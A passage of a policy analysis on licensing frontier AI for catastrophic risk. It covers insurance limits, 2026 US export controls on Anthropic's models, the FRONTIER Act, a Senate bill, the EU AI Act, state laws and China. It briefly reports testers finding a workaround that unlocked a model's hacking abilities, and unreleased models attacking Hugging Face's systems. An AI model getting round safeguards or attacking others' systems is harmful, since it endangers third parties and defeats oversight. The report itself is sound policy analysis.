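For 100 policies, that is about 46 with an exponent of 1.2 and about 316 with an exponent of 0.8. In the second case, capital needs grow faster than premiums, so each new policy makes the insurer less secure. Trout and colleagues warn that AI losses could reach this point, and see early signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as incidents per unit of use become rarer. AI claims may also not be independent, because so many businesses use the same three companies' models that one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

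An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays, but then somebody else bears the rest. It can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Suppose a $1 billion bond has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying out. The expected loss is $1 million a year, but investors who want an extra 5% a year for putting $1 billion at risk will charge $50 million a year. AI also lacks an agreed measurement that could trigger the payment, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

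Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. For a single catastrophe, they expect private markets to provide limited cover up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. They put American losses at about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion from COVID-19. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, and several co-authors work for insurers. Their interest in a larger market makes their pessimism about cover for the largest losses more credible.

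### A government backstop and its moral hazard

Only governments have enough money to cover losses above the private limit. Trout and colleagues argue that a government is already the insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. An explicit promise to pay would let it demand something in return, such as better security or a fee. It would also reassure private insurers, who withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly after the 2001 attacks that aircraft were grounded and large construction projects stopped. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a government backstop highest of the options for capacity but lowest for near-term political prospects, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

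The danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $2 billion a year and made the catastrophe ten times less likely, but it saved the developer only $450 million a year in expected liability. If the government paid for everything above $50 billion, the safeguard would save the developer $45 million a year. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged this kind of risk-taking.

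A fee equal to the expected cost of the promise would correct the incentive. The developer would pay about $10 billion a year without the safeguard and $1 billion with it, so the safeguard would be well worth buying. A model exactly at the licence limit of 5 in a million would pay about $50 million. However, a developer that persuaded the government to accept a risk estimate of a tenth of the true figure would save nine-tenths of the fee. An independent party would therefore have to set the fee, perhaps underwriters like those in Carpenter and colleagues' proposal.

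No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. They think insuring smaller disasters with similar causes might still help prevent extinction, because insurers would have a financial reason to control those causes.

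## Judging existing rules and bills as licensing regimes

No government yet licenses frontier AI against a published limit on catastrophic risk, though several have built parts of such a system. We can identify those parts by checking whether each regime requires developers to get permission, which activity the permission covers, what risk limit applies, who estimates the risk, and how developers can appeal. The United States is the hardest to classify, because its government disclaimed licensing in June 2026 and ten days later required a licence for two AI models.

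### The American events of 2026

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
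2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It allows 30 days for the review; a draft had allowed 90, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The public could still face a long wait. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the partners, and that the order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access.

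On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

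The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique it had seen demonstrated found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government published no assessment that outsiders could use to judge between these accounts. Anthropic also argued that recalling every model with a narrow workaround would stop nearly all new releases. This is right, because no developer can yet block every workaround. A regulator therefore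 has to decide how much risk from workarounds to accept, and the letter contained no such limit.

Events then moved quickly:

- **25 June.** Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. It was the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
- **26 June.** Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 "at their request", meaning the government's.
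- **End of June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls. A licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 returned, with new safeguards that hand users over to weaker models more often, according to Londoño.
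- **8 July.** Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

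At the end of September the president signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Duball describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

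An auditor can find problems under the accord, but neither the auditor nor the government gains any power to stop a model. The companies also hire the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest similar to that of the Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's arrangement a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

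### Whether the American system is licensing

The administration says it acted on a specific danger and that companies remain free to decide when to release their models. At a House committee hearing in July, a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the June letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials feared that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use the models to find flaws in software, according to DW. There is a reasonable case for acting fast, since Fable 5 was already on the market, Congress had passed no law for the situation, and a new rule would have taken months.

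Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. This statement is the critics' best evidence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard, helps choose who gets early access and influences the release date, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy, which could let officials give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other.

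Londoño reaches much the same view from a libertarian position. Nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make the next one safe enough. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished. Formally, the developer could go ahead, but after June few developers would feel free to do so.

Judged by the four parts of a licence, Anthropic faced a true licensing requirement for foreign access to two models for about two and a half weeks. It could not provide that access without permission, had to satisfy officials before they would lift the ban, and accepted conditions in return. OpenAI faced no legal prohibition, so GPT-5.6 was not licensed in the strict sense. The present system could fairly be called an unwritten licence, which a developer can ignore, though nobody can calculate the risk of doing so.

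The order's review process could miss some tail risks. The classified tests measure hacking ability, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review. The process also applies to the release of models, and the order has no provision for developers to consult anyone before testing them internally. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

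### Statutory authority and agency procedure

A president cannot create a compulsory licence by order alone. Just Security notes that the June order invokes no statute, and that a mandatory system would need an existing or new law. The Commerce letter did cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, but it is doubtful that the Act covers access to an AI model.

When an engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the model's weights never leave Anthropic's computers, so it is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic has exported. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the Commerce Department lacks that power today.

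The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to an AI model an export when it does not do so for ordinary programs.

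The letter's other basis was a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such private letters, for example to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one so broad.

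Even if the courts accepted all of this, export law would be a poor basis for licensing. It restricts foreigners' access, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer with good identity checks could keep serving Americans, and one with an all-American staff could train and use a dangerous model in the United States without exporting anything.

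Export law also gives companies few procedural protections. An agency that wants to bind an industry must normally publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision, and a court can overturn an arbitrary decision. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements. Kessler added that a private letter does not need the sign-off from other departments that an ordinary export licence gets. Challengers can therefore argue only that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that officials had exceeded the statute. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether the letter was lawful.

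### Licensing and free speech

Congress could solve the problems of authority and procedure by passing a licensing law, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are government orders that prevent speech before it happens, are unconstitutional.

The closest precedent for a licence is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring cinemas to get films approved before showing them. The court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, that any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. The first requirement would reverse the most important feature of a safety licence, which is that the developer must prove the model safe. The regulator would instead have to prove it dangerous, so an inconclusive review would end with the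 model's release.

It is far from certain that *Freedman* applies to AI models. In *Bernstein* (1999), a panel of appeals judges held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint, since programmers use code to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. In *Corley* (2001), a different appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

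Model weights seem closer to the DVD program, because people don't read those billions of numbers to learn the developer's opinions. A model's answers look more like speech, but the law is unsettled even for them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected.

A licence to train a model is probably the easiest kind to defend in court, because training publishes nothing. A licence to release one is more open to challenge. Legislators could protect it by covering only catastrophic abilities, setting deadlines for the agency and giving developers quick access to a judge. A numerical risk limit would also help, because courts are especially suspicious of licences that officials can refuse for any reason they like. A licence would be most likely to fail if officials privately demanded changes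 to a model's political answers as a condition of release, as Conner fears.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, looks more like a licence than any other bill before Congress does. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer joined an Energy Department testing programme and handed over whatever the department requested, which could include the weights and the training data. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

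However, the bill sets no pass mark. The department would test the model and give the developer a report on its risks, but no finding would block the release. Even if the tests suggested a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, the developer could legally deploy the model immediately.

The sponsors seem to have intended this, because they present the programme as a way to gather evidence. The department would have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This resembles the gradual path of American drug regulation that Carpenter and Ezell described, and it has the same weakness, which is that regulators might first learn from a disaster.

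The evidence might also be less useful because "adverse AI incidents" are defined so broadly. The department is to collect data on the likelihood of these incidents, which is an unusually direct instruction to estimate probabilities. But they include any loss of control, which covers a model behaving contrary to its instructions, as chatbots do every day. The measured likelihood would be close to 100% for almost any model, whether or not it could kill anyone. To learn about the tail, the department would have to sort incidents by severity and report an exceedance probability for each level.

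Officials might still be able to delay a release. The ban lasts until the developer has supplied everything they request, and the bill neither limits the number of requests nor provides an appeal. A company with a safe model could therefore wait longer than one with a dangerous model if officials asked it for more information.

The ban covers only release outside the developer's custody. Developers would have to take part in the testing once they take steps to start a training run, but they could use the finished model internally without finishing the tests. The Energy Secretary would need a vote of Congress to change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is a serious limitation if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about tenfold a year. The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

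### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers more than the Senate bill. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as the text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
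| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past 36 months | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

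A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $30 billion of investors' money on research but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework, auditor or verifier. A secretive start-up with dangerous models could easily be in this position.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising the spending thresholds makes sense as costs and inflation rise. But the thresholds for computation should go down, because models need less computation every year to reach the same abilities.

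The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The low threshold is useful because it covers accidents small enough to happen more than once. But a developer could argue that a one in a million chance is too small to be "material", which would exclude much of the tail.

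Verifiers would judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is the fourth form of risk limit described earlier, and its strictness depends on the benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's benefits are worth $100 billion a year and that a life is worth $10 million:

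| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cost | Highest yearly frequency that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | 200 a year |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 100 |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 800,000 |

Compared with the limit of 5 in a million used in the earlier examples, the bill's test is four times as strict for human extinction but 2,000 times as lax for a million deaths. A verifier that left out extinction as too speculative could therefore approve a model with an almost 1% yearly chance of killing a million people. The bill does not tell verifiers how to value a life or which scenarios to include. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and much would depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepted.

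The test also applies to each model separately, so twenty models could each pass even if their combined risk far exceeded any level a legislature would have agreed to.

The verifiers are a compulsory version of the independent verification organisations in Ball's proposal. The department would license them, and would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turned out to fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers good reason to report problems. Other features of the bill weaken that incentive. The developer picks and pays the verifier, and victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Ball's proposal gave legal protection to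 developers that joined, but the House bill gives it to the verifiers instead.

The FRONTIER Act would require a licence for verifiers but not for developers. Verifiers would have full access to the developer's staff, records and systems, and would report at least every six months. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier. The verifier would give an opinion on the response within a week, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the department. The model could stay in use throughout. A negative opinion would have no automatic effect, and only an imminent danger would lead to one of the emergency orders described in the previous section.

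The requirement for large developers would be a registration scheme by the definition in the first section, although it looks like a prohibition. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that has spent at least a billion dollars on AI.

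The bill improves on most alternatives by covering internal use as fully as release and by letting officials add a risk limit later. The department must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each framework must contain risk thresholds. After the usual public notice and comment, officials could require developers to state those thresholds as yearly probabilities.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill targets.

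Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. This bill and the Senate's will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

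### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require permission to train or release a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. No American regulator has powers this strong over a frontier model under a law written for AI. But it is up to the Commission to find fault, and developers may continue unless it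 objects.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A developer that signs it must model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and estimate the probability and severity. It must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin and proceed only if the model meets its criteria. The developer reports all this to the Commission around the time of release. The code comes closer than any other rule in force to requiring a tail-risk assessment.

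It does not set a limit, however, because each developer writes its own criteria. The criteria must at least include levels of model capability, but estimates may be in numbers, bands or words, so a developer could comply without stating a probability. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused in 2025. A developer that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act.

The Act's treatment of research is its most disputed part. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. On one reading, OpenAI's July tests were outside the law because the models were unreleased. Against that reading, developers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, which would be odd if the law did not apply until release. An attack on another company's live systems is also hard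 to describe as laboratory research. However, the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do, and OpenAI did not set out to attack anyone.

The second reading makes more sense for tail risk, since a catastrophe could happen in several ways before a model goes on sale. But companies should not have to guess which reading applies, and a licensing law could avoid this by naming the steps that need permission.

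### American states and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before or at release, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same cutoffs as the FRONTIER Act, 50 deaths or $1 billion. Developers don't need permission, and they choose their own thresholds. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

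New York came closer to setting a risk limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law into line with California's. The original standard was vague, and the developer would have applied it first, with the state able to sue afterwards. But it would have made deploying a very dangerous model illegal in itself, which neither state's law now does. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors group Illinois's SB 315 with these laws.

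China is the only one of these jurisdictions that routinely makes developers wait for an official decision. Under 2023 rules, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. This is formally only a filing, but in practice officials examine the model, and the company cannot launch until they accept it.

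It has a numerical pass mark. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

These figures do not measure tail risk. Most of the 31 dangers in the standard concern the content of answers, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or forbidden remarks, but a model that gave usable weapon instructions to one attacker in 20 would be disastrous. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%, and only for questions like those in the test. The rules also exempt organisations that develop and use a model without offering it to the public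 in China, so they do not cover internal use.

China's system shows that a government can review many models before launch without halting its AI industry. It is weaker evidence that a government could review models for catastrophic risk, because a tester can judge in seconds whether an answer is politically acceptable but cannot assess catastrophic risk that quickly.

| Regime | Is permission required? | For what? | Risk limit | Whose estimate? | Appeal |
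|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, until withdrawn | Foreign access to two models | None published | The government's, unpublished | Only a lawsuit over legal authority or the Constitution |
| US voluntary framework | Not in law | Release of models with strong hacking abilities | Classified threshold for review; no published standard for release | The government's, from classified tests | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
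| US accord, September 2026 | No | Internal controls and audits | None published | The companies', checked by auditors they hire | No decision to appeal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Participation, not approval | Release above 10²⁶ operations | None | The Energy Department's | None in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration only | Development, release and internal use | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, but failure does not itself stop the model | The developer's, checked by a licensed verifier for the largest | Hearing and court review of emergency orders |
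| EU AI Act and code | No; notice required | Models with systemic risk; pre-release research disputed | Set by each developer | The developer's; the Commission can run its own tests | EU courts |
| California and New York | No | Mainly large developers' frameworks, reports and incidents | Set by each developer | The developer's | State courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| China | Yes, in practice | Public services that can influence opinion | 90% acceptable answers and 95% refusals; none for catastrophe | The company's tests, checked by officials | Ordinary administrative review |
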